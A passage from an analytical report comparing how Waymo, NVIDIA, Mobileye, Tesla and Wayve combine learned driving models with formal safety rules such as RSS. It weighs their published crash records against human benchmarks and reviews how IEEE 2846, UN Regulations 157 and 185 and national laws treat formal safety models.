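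RSS has separate formulas for lengthwise and sideways distance, while NVIDIA's Safety Force Field handles both directions together. RSS also includes rules about right of way, while NVIDIA deliberately separated obstacle avoidance from the "long tail of complicated rules of the road". The Safety Force Field's single principle is easier to state and probably easier to verify, but another component has to determine who should have given way.

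The name "Safety Force Field" has since disappeared from NVIDIA's main safety descriptions. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* doesn't mention it and says that the company pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". The two-stack design clearly keeps the function that Ng described, a supervisor with a veto. It is unknown whether the design also keeps the original mathematics, since engineers could have kept it under another name or replaced it with simpler rules.

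Mobileye still presents RSS as part of its system. In 2025 it listed RSS and its crowdsourced map under "abstraction", as structured logic that reduces variance. In the same account, Mobileye named compound AI as the basis of Mobileye Chauffeur, its system for driving with eyes off the road, and Mobileye Drive, its driverless system. This supports the claim that RSS remains in current designs, but does not show how it is used in them. The formulas could restrict the planner's options in advance, reject its output, or penalise unsafe behaviour during training.

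An older Mobileye page is more definite and describes an automated car that brakes whenever the gap becomes unsafe. But the page is about what engineers can program a car to do, and it still lists an IEEE standard published in 2022 as forthcoming. It doesn't give the parameter values used in cars on sale, so two products could both "use RSS" and keep very different distances.

### Components in each system

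The table summarises these accounts, including the earlier descriptions by Elluswamy, Kendall and Mobileye. "Documented" means that the company has described the component and its function in writing, so even these entries depend on the company's own word. "Claimed" means that the company or an executive has asserted it in general terms. "Unknown" means that the descriptions don't settle the matter.

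| Question | Waymo | NVIDIA with Mercedes | Mobileye | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an explicit sensing state? | Documented, alongside embeddings | Documented in the conventional stack | Documented | Claimed as an intermediate output; its role in planning is unknown | Unknown |
| Is prediction separate? | Documented as a separate output of a shared decoder | Documented in the conventional stack | Unknown | Claimed to have no fixed boundary with planning | Unknown |
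| Is the planner learned? | Documented | Documented, with a conventional planner beside it | Claimed, in combination with purpose-built algorithms | Claimed | Claimed |
| Does a separate safety layer check the output? | Documented; its limits are unknown | Documented; how it chooses a plan is unknown | RSS claimed; how it acts is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Where are learned world models used? | Documented in driving, simulation and evaluation | Documented in simulation; claimed in perception | Unknown; generated scenes documented in training | Claimed in training and testing | Claimed in training and testing |

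Tesla and Wayve account for most of the unknown entries, and both could have checks they do not advertise. The three companies with a documented sensing state all say they use explicit structure for safety. This could be because a useful check needs distances and speeds, or because companies with such a check are more eager to publish it.

### Which hand-written models lost

The companies' systems no longer rely mainly on hand-written planners to drive the car. Tesla removed its planner, Wayve never relied on one, and Waymo now uses a generative model to propose the car's path. NVIDIA has kept a conventional planner as a parallel system. Mobileye is a partial exception because it combines learned planning with purpose-built algorithms.

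Companies also rely less on hand-written traffic forecasts. Waymo's decoder learns to predict other road users, and its simulator includes learned traffic that reacts to the car. Both go well beyond assuming that everyone will keep their speed and direction. But RSS never tried to forecast traffic in this sense, and a learned forecast cannot replace RSS's limits on what a car must be ready for.

The companies' descriptions suggest that they moved safety rules out of the planner rather than abandoning them. The rules now appear in rewards, data filters and test criteria, and Waymo and NVIDIA also use them to check the model's output. Nobody has published a comparison in which a company removed RSS from a production car and found that the car drove equally safely without it, so the evidence does not show that the safety specification became unnecessary.

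Waymo's planner practises in simulation, where it receives rewards or penalties for what it does. Explicit objects and road elements provide part of this feedback. When the Critic finds poor behaviour in real driving, the company also generates better alternatives and trains on them. Someone has to decide what the Critic counts as poor, in traffic law and safety as well as in the smoothness of turns and braking. Its settings therefore contain much of the judgement that engineers used to write into a planner.

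Like a reward, filtering the data before training makes the desired behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. NVIDIA says that it removes "undesirable behaviors and biases" from its training data, and Tesla removed rolling stops from its own.

Test criteria are the best documented of the three. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, give examples of requirements with a permitted failure rate attached:

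| Requirement | Automation level | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No unnecessary emergency braking at high speed | Level 2 | One failure per 10,000 hours |
| No collision that may cause serious injury when crossing or turning at a junction without protected right of way | Level 2++ | One conflict that people could not generally control per 20,000 hours |
| No camera error about an obstacle that matters for a lane change | Level 4 | One failure per 10,000 hours |

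To demonstrate the second target with 95 percent confidence, engineers need about 60,000 hours without a failure, or about 95,000 hours with one failure. They can reduce the work by simulating only the junctions in those hours. A million cars that only just met the target and each drove for an hour a day would have 50 such conflicts daily, which shows how much a Level 2++ system still relies on its driver. These figures are illustrative, and NVIDIA may hold its products to stricter targets.

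For fatal crashes, Topan and colleagues consider rates of one per 10 million to 100 million hours, roughly ten times better than human drivers. Mobileye's 2017 target was a thousand times better than human drivers. Topan and colleagues accept Mobileye's earlier argument that no development fleet can drive enough to prove such a rate, but they use simulation to address the problem. To check how far a simulator can be trusted, they rerun recorded drives in it with the same software and sensor data, then measure where the results diverge. This tests the simulator on situations the fleet has already encountered. It gives less assurance about what happens after a new planner makes a manoeuvre that no recording contains, which was Mobileye's original objection to simulators.

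This testing also uses formal safety models. Some of the evaluation programs use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates the positions and speeds from which a road user could end up in a collision. NVIDIA uses the resulting safety zones to decide which obstacles matter for a given driving task. Misplacing a parked car far down the road then counts less against a detector than misplacing a cyclist beside the lane the car is about to enter. The calculation resembles the worst-case reasoning of RSS, but it is used only to evaluate recorded or simulated driving, so it cannot make the car brake.

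## Crash and intervention records from public roads

Crash records are the most direct evidence of how safely these systems drive, but crash counts mean little without the miles driven. Waymo and Tesla publish mileage for cars without a safety driver. Mobileye has no driverless passenger service yet.

### Who drives without a safety driver

Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles in more than ten US cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla has removed the safety monitors from most of its robotaxi operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's permitting rules require them. In late October 2026 the Texas register listed 970 Tesla robotaxis, almost half of them Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. May Mobility,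 a smaller US company, says it has run cars without safety drivers at three sites, according to *VW ID. Buzz* (2026). Amazon's Zoox also operates driverless vehicles.

Mobileye's largest driverless project is with Volkswagen, whose electric ID. Buzz van carries Mobileye's driving system with 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA began carrying pre-registered passengers in Hamburg in 2026, using up to five vans in an area of about ten square kilometres. SMARTmania's *Volkswagen chystá robotické taxi, autonomní vozy již testuje v Hamburku* reports that a trained attendant rides in each van and that MOIA hopes for approval to remove the attendants in 2027. MOIA also started rides on three fixed routes in Lake Nona, Florida, with an operator on board, according to Buzzarena's *Face à des ventes qui s'écroulent, Volkswagen change de stratégie*. Volkswagen planned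 to build about 500 pre-series vans during 2026 and begin series production in 2027.

In June 2026 Mobileye announced its own US robotaxi service. CNA (2026) reports that the company plans to put about 100 cars in one large city from 2027 and to reach roughly 17,000 over five years. In October Volkswagen exhibited an ID. Buzz built around NVIDIA's computing platform. This gives Volkswagen an alternative to Mobileye, though *Volkswagen trasforma l'ID. Buzz in un robotaxi modulare con 26 sensori* points out that it does not mean Volkswagen has decided to replace Mobileye.

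The company that invented RSS has no driverless crash record to compare with Waymo's or Tesla's. Its vans in Hamburg and Florida have someone on board who can intervene, and five vans would take many years to produce a useful crash rate.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that police recorded for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most and assumes 32 percent of injury crashes among human drivers go unreported.

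On this basis, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about 183. The rates are 3.77 and 0.67 per million miles, a reduction of 82 percent. The count includes injuries to anyone involved, whoever was at fault. With 183 crashes, the 95 percent interval for Waymo's rate, allowing only for chance, is roughly 0.58 to 0.78, so the difference is too large to be due to luck. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the reduction would still be 74 percent.

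The figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95 percent. The interval for that reduction is roughly 85 to 99 percent, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
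| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These updates follow the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers that covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 percent less frequent than for human drivers (95 percent interval 87 to 99), and junction crashes that set off an airbag were 91 percent less frequent (76 to 98). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent with Waymo.

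Front-to-rear crashes fell least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals do not separate crashes in which the Waymo car ran into someone from those in which it was hit, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, described in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was hit by another car. Under RSS, the motorcyclist would normally be responsible for the first collision, but it still counts against Waymo in a comparison that ignores fault.

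### Outside checks on the comparison

Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage, so outside results are valuable. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes a comparison published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. The IIHS reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and estimated that police would have recorded only 22 percent of them if a person had been driving. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the crashes that police would have recorded, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is 68 percent lower, though allowing for chance, the difference could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 76 percent.

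The results vary more by city. IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, but the choice of benchmark probably matters too. Waymo's benchmark injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco, adjusted for location, is 6.71 per million miles, nearly three times its benchmark for Los Angeles. Both studies find a clear overall advantage, but its size is less certain than Waymo's narrow intervals imply.

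Critics quoted by Infobae object that the average human-driven car is old and its driver may be inattentive, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data counter much of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern driver assistance.

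Empty cars could also make Waymo look safer than it is. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who can get hurt, so the same collision is more likely to count as an injury crash. But crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle fell by 82 percent too, and that measure depends much less on who is in the car, so the effect is probably small.

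### Tesla's driverless miles and what zero injuries can show

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Its Robotaxi Safety Report covers 3.1 million miles from 22 January to 18 October 2026, two thirds of them in Austin. Tesla reports no injuries caused by its robotaxis, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

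A record of zero events does not imply a rate of zero. If crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, or 0.97 per million miles when n is 3.1 million. The table compares this limit with Tesla's estimates for human drivers.

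| Event, per million miles | Human drivers (Tesla's estimate) | Upper limit for Tesla's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 2.9 | 0.97 |
| Collision with an airbag deployment | 1.3 | 0.97 |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.17 | 0.97 |

For injuries, the upper limit is a third of the human rate, which is evidence of safe driving. For collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, it is almost six times the human rate, because human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.5 such collisions over that distance. Tesla would need nearly 18 million miles without one to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers on this measure. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported an earlier record in July, which by the same calculation could rule out only incident rates above 7.9 per million miles.

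Tesla's count of zero injury crashes also excludes collisions in which the robotaxi did not make first contact. In one excluded case, another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a stationary robotaxi, and an occupant of the vehicle that started the crash went to hospital. Waymo would include a crash like this. Counting it raises Tesla's upper limit to about 1.5 per million miles. This is still below its estimate for human drivers, but the comparison is fair only if that estimate leaves out the same kinds of crash. With or without this crash, Tesla's upper limit is above Waymo's rate of 0.67, so the data cannot show which company's cars injure fewer people.

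Critics have drawn the opposite conclusion from federal crash reports. In February 2026 the news site Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, almost four times as often as Tesla says people do, according to Fortune (2026). The estimate was based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. But companies must report almost any contact, and several of these crashes happened at 1 to 4 mph. If police would have recorded 22 percent of the 14, the share that IIHS found for other companies' cars, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. Three crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, and safety monitors may have prevented others.

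By late November, the federal file contained 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes with a median speed of 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Dividing 43 by Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles would give a misleading rate, because some crashes happened with a monitor on board and the mileage excludes those trips. Headlines about eight Cybercab crashes in two months also combine different fleets, since four of the eight involved test cars with a steering wheel and a human driver. Those four include both crashes known to have caused injuries.

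A crash involving a driverless car may not be the software's fault. Unredacted reports show that remote operators were driving in at least two Tesla crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and another hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph.

### Supervised driving and intervention counts

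Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* reports Tesla's claim that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) have one major collision per 2.9 million miles, compared with one per 505,000 miles for the average US driver. Tesla partly estimates the US average, using data from its own manually driven cars to divide national crashes between highways and other roads.

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is better because it removes differences between vehicles. *Article 39*, a Tesla safety dashboard, reports 99 percent fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with the supervised system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But drivers choose when to use the system and can take over if a lane change looks dangerous, so the figure does not predict how the software would perform alone.

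Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that the supervised record is getting worse. Federal reports for January to September 2026 list 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with an airbag deployment, 414 of them away from highways. Both the highway and non-highway counts more than doubled in a year, and Motorhead says crashes rose faster than miles driven. However, the share of miles driven away from highways also grew, from 36 to 42 percent. City driving is harder, so this shift would raise the overall crash rate even if the software had not changed.

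Some drivers log how often they have to take over, and enthusiasts combine these logs into a figure for miles between interventions. Such figures can give early hints of a change between software versions, but they are weak evidence about safety. The volunteers are not a random sample, and they choose their own routes. They also decide which situations count as critical. If the car approaches a parked van too fast, a cautious driver brakes and records an intervention, while a bolder one waits and the car slows down by itself. Nobody knows how many recorded interventions prevented a crash.

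Mobileye estimated in 2024 that Tesla's software needed a critical intervention every 10 hours. At an average of 30 mph, that would be one every 300 miles. If the supervised car has one major collision per 2.9 million miles, there would be almost 10,000 interventions per collision. If one in 100 interventions was necessary to prevent a major collision, the software alone would crash about 100 times as often as the supervised car, and if one in 1,000 was, about ten times as often. The intervention count doesn't show how many were necessary.

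Incident databases that rely on news and public submissions have a related problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles from such a database, but the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California. The incidents also include near misses that no driver would report to the police, so the rate is not comparable to the human crash rate, even though the two look similar.

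### Individual failures and the rules that might have covered them

According to Infobae, Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams. Unlike an overall crash rate, individual cases can show which part of a system failed.

In January 2026 a child ran into a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo says its car detected a person and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before the impact, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). On this account, perception and braking both worked, and the remaining question is whether 17 mph was too fast. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so a car that began to brake at

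√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

would have stopped within the same distance. The collision depended on a difference of about 1 mph in the speed the planner had chosen before the child was visible.

If there was a fault in this case, it was in the specification. RSS covers the case, but as with the pedestrian behind the van, whether the car is responsible depends on the version. Under the latest version of the 2017 paper, the car is probably blameless if 17 mph was reasonable for that street. Under Mobileye's early white paper, which compares the car's speed with the child's, the car would be responsible because it averaged about 11 or 12 mph while braking, faster than most children run.

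In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars over software that caused collisions with chains and gates. RSS can treat a fixed barrier as a vehicle with a speed of zero, so an RSS safety layer would have made the car brake if perception had reported the barrier to it. Perception may have missed a thin chain, or it may have detected the chain and the planner may have treated it as passable. The brief public account of the recall does not identify which part failed.

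*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (The Verge Today, 2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The original RSS rules would not have prevented this, because a stationary car does not cause a collision. The fault was probably in planning, or in a specification that gave too little priority to clearing the way. Hasuo's extension of RSS to goals could in principle require the car to reach a place where it blocks nobody, but someone would have to write that rule. Such delays rarely appear in federal crash data, so Waymo's injury statistics do not reflect them.

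The RSS rules also don't cover potholes. AutoGuide reports that in August 2026 a Tesla Cybercab carrying a safety monitor hit a big, water-filled pothole while driving through a parking lot at 5 mph. Elluswamy had used a Tesla's detour around a puddle to show what learned judgement can do. The Cybercab either failed to recognise the pothole or misjudged it, and a formula for distances between road users would not have corrected either mistake.

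### Why the record cannot isolate the architecture

Waymo and Tesla differ in too many other ways for Waymo's good record to show that systems with explicit structure and a separate check are safer than a single network. Waymo's current car has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, while Tesla relies on cameras. Tesla's remote staff can drive the car, whereas those at other companies usually only advise the software. In September Tesla's service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., mostly on slower streets. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has had far longer to find rare failures. Its cars also use a learned planner that engineers train end to end, so their record is not evidence that hand-written planning is better.

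Companies with similar equipment can have very different crash records. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars in San Francisco and found that those of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, although both companies used lidar, radar and cameras. Engineering quality and operating decisions can evidently matter as much as the type of system.

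Missing mileage also limits the comparison. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company had voluntarily disclosed its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the regulator. This method doesn't require mileage, but it cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

A direct test would compare the same cars with and without one component, such as Waymo's validation layer. If removing the layer doubled the injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, about 35 million miles with each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Waymo added about 50 million miles between its last two safety reports, so its fleet is large enough. But if removing the layer did double the crash rate, the test would cause more than 20 additional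 injury crashes. A safer test would use the layer's records. Engineers could simulate the car following each rejected path and count the collisions avoided and the unnecessary stops. Waymo has not published such an analysis.

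## What standards and regulators adopted from formal safety models

The designers of RSS wanted regulators to set the values in their formulas, such as how hard a car must expect the one ahead to brake. No major regulator appears to have done so. The nearest equivalent is a UN rule for motorway driving, which fixes reaction times and braking rates for one manoeuvre. Newer rules mostly leave developers to choose a standard of safe driving and justify it to an assessor.

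### IEEE 2846 and the assumptions behind a model

In April 2022, a working group of the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard that covers only the assumptions that safety models make about other road users. It contains no formal safety model, although IEEE still lists the group's original subject as a "Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making". Jack Weast of Intel, a co-author of the study on ice and slopes, chaired the group for more than two years. Francesca Favaro of Waymo then became acting chair, with a secretary from Uber (IEEE, 2022).

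The standard lists the minimum set of assumptions a safety model must consider in each of several traffic scenarios. These are limits on physical quantities such as speed, acceleration and response time. For example, a model for following another car must include a limit on how hard that car might brake, which is b_max in RSS.

The standard lets developers choose the values they assume. One developer could assume that the car ahead brakes at up to 5 m/s² and another that it brakes at up to 8 m/s², and their cars would keep very different distances. IEEE (2024) describes a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, as guidance on finding reasonably foreseeable values, updating them as a scene develops, and checking them against the model's output. The companion document doesn't set values that every car must use.

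Both documents also have a narrow scope. The IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, states that the 2022 standard excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian could therefore have a fully compliant safety model. The 2022 edition remains current. IEEE has approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, which adds scenarios and road users, but the working group still lists its publication as pending.

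The standard does not fit a single end-to-end network well. The network may have learned to leave room for sudden braking, but nobody can look up the braking rate it allows for. Its developer could apply the standard to a separate model used in a safety layer, in the training rewards or in the tests. Without such a model, the developer has little to apply the standard to, and the standard is voluntary.

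### Regulation 157 and its model driver

Governments agree international vehicle rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body. Its Regulation 157, from 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Their speed limit was 60 km/h until an amendment raised it to 130 km/h. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another. The second requirement is almost the same as the fifth rule of RSS.

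For cut-ins, the regulation gives "preventable" a numerical meaning. If a slower car moves in at a steady speed, the system must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is greater than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. This is the time needed to react for 0.35 seconds and then brake at 6 m/s² until the speeds match. The measurement starts when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane line, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that.

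Guidance attached to the regulation also describes a competent and careful human driver, who notices a risk when another car has drifted 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. This model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². The automated car should avoid any crash that the model driver would have avoided.

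The table compares these rules with RSS when a car travelling at 40 km/h moves in front of one travelling at 60.

| Rule | Gap needed | Assumption about the car moving in |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, braking requirement | 4.5 m | Keeps its speed |
| Regulation 157, model driver | 10 m | Keeps its speed |
| RSS, German highway set | 35 m | May brake at 8 m/s² |
| RSS, Intel's defaults | 62 m | May brake at 8 m/s² |

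The two figures for Regulation 157 are closer than they look, because the model driver's gap is measured when the drift becomes noticeable and shrinks by several metres before the other car crosses the line. The difference from RSS is much larger because Regulation 157 determines whether a crash was avoidable, while RSS determines whether a gap is long enough to avoid a crash whatever the other driver might do next, including an emergency stop.

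Regulation 157 and RSS can require similar distances for ordinary following, depending on the RSS parameters. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires at least 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds. RSS requires 25.8 metres with the German highway parameters and 52 metres with Intel's defaults. A learned planner that copied the Michigan drivers' highway average of 1.42 seconds would follow too closely at that speed to satisfy either.

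The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared RSS with three alternatives in simulated cut-ins: the regulation's braking requirement, the regulation's model driver, and the centre's own "fuzzy" model. The fuzzy model brakes gradually as the gap falls from a safe distance towards an unsafe one. The safe distance is the follower's stopping distance under comfortable braking, including a reaction time, minus the leader's stopping distance under hard braking, plus a margin. This is essentially the RSS formula without the assumed acceleration. The amended international regulation includes the fuzzy model as a second description of a competent driver. It uses the model to judge whether a crash was preventable and does not require the car to calculate the formula.

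An end-to-end system could meet these requirements without a sensing state, because an examiner can measure gaps and collisions from outside the car. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), a paper from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, describes a similar use of RSS thresholds, as one option for the "safety envelope" metrics in SAE J3237. Some of these metrics need no data from the driving system.

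### Safety cases and UL 4600

Such a formula is much harder to write for every street than for a motorway lane, and regulators have turned to safety cases instead. A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. For the pedestrian behind the van, a developer might claim that its car passes parked vehicles at a speed that keeps the risk to hidden pedestrians acceptably low. The evidence could be simulated encounters, track tests with dummies and records of near-misses. The developer would also have to argue that this evidence represents the streets where the car will drive.

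UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Its principal author was Koopman, who calculated how much ice lengthens the RSS distance. Shinde and colleagues call the standard "goal-based", and it does not prescribe an architecture or set a pass mark for driving. A developer could use the RSS proofs as part of the argument but would also need evidence about friction, brakes and perception. An end-to-end developer could rely on test results instead, but would then face Mobileye's objection about how much driving it takes to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

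### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum approved two parallel sets of rules for automated driving at Level 3 and above, a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can write into their own law. All three voted for the template, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

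The binding version, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the regulation to take effect in about a month.

Both versions require an audited safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment and a data recorder in the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records Japan's representative explaining that both versions rely on these requirements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Under the overall standard, the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.

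The new rules do not define that driver with one set of reaction times, as Regulation 157 does. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept. They could compare the car with a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly or combine methods, and the guidance would not favour any method in advance. One manufacturer could therefore use RSS to define careful driving, while another used a comparison with crash statistics.

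The draft also included a requirement close to the central promise of RSS. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of automated cars, quotes a clause that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The alliance objects that this requirement is absolute and does not account for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and stopping distances. The technical definition of "cause" in RSS addresses part of the objection. The draft only acknowledged in a footnote that causation is complex, so a developer would have to supply its own definition. RSS provides one of the few that a program can check.

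The process requirements could be demanding for end-to-end developers. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible, and the alliance complains that the draft rules on this cover even the qualifications of individual staff. A company that tests its planner in a learned world model would need evidence that the model depicts rare accidents correctly. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, values the safety management requirement because it should keep safety claims valid through software updates. A developer whose system is a single network might therefore have to recheck much of its safety case each time it retrains the network.

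Regulators also still have to decide whom the car must protect. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Experts noted that an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the question. A learned planner picks up some implicit rule about which animals to brake for from the drivers in its training recordings, but that rule would have to be justified in a safety case.

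### National rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard as the UN rules. Its safety principles must aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a phrase the UN rules use with the adjectives reversed. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance for the UN rules that would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard and account for national differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Neither the Act nor the proposal requires an end-to-end developer to build a safety layer or list the objects its car detects. The developer has to show how safely the car drives, but can choose how to do so.

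China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It is separate from the 2019 Chinese industry standard based on RSS. China's representative told the UN working party that the new standard builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must bring itself to a safe state and must be able to change lanes to do so. This requirement is closer to Hasuo's extension of RSS to goals than to the original RSS rules. Ordinary driving recordings contain few such lane changes, so an end-to-end developer would probably have to create them in simulation or add a separate fallback planner.

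The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked whether the UN draft would fit US law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The alliance points out that federal standards must be objective and measurable, and that "competent and careful" is neither. Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria, along with independent review to keep safety cases from becoming "unreviewed self-attestations". A safe-distance formula would suit US law better than a safety case, because an examiner could measure whether a car complies. The alliance asks for scenario-based measures but does not propose RSS.

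Consumer Reports also cites a survey in which 79 percent of US adults supported a "vision test" to show that automated cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would cover the errors that IEEE 2846 leaves out. An end-to-end car could be tested on the road by whether it responds correctly. If the car also outputs a sensing state, its developer could show whether it had detected the person or slowed down for some other reason.

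### Rejection or partial adoption

Regulators arguably did not adopt formal safety models. None of these rules requires RSS, and all except Regulation 157 leave reaction times and braking rates largely to the developer. The IEEE group set out to write a formal model but published a list of assumptions instead. A company could, in principle, win approval under the UN rules for a car that runs a single network with no explicit safety specification, if its evidence were good enough.

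The other reading is that regulators kept the underlying idea, that a car must be safe against reasonable behaviour by others but not against everything, and left the equations to developers. This fits IEEE 2846 and Regulation 157 well, since both depend on what a driver can reasonably foresee, and Regulation 157 even includes a stopping-distance calculation. It fits the 2026 UN rules less well because they compare the car with a good driver, and a developer can make that comparison statistically without stating how hard it expects the car ahead to brake.

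The designers of RSS wanted society to decide publicly how cautious a car should be, but regulators did not adopt that part of the proposal. Under a safety case, the developer makes the decision and an assessor then reviews it, often in documents the public never sees. Two approved cars could pass the same parked van at different speeds, one at 30 km/h and the other at 45 km/h, and each developer could have a defensible argument for its choice.

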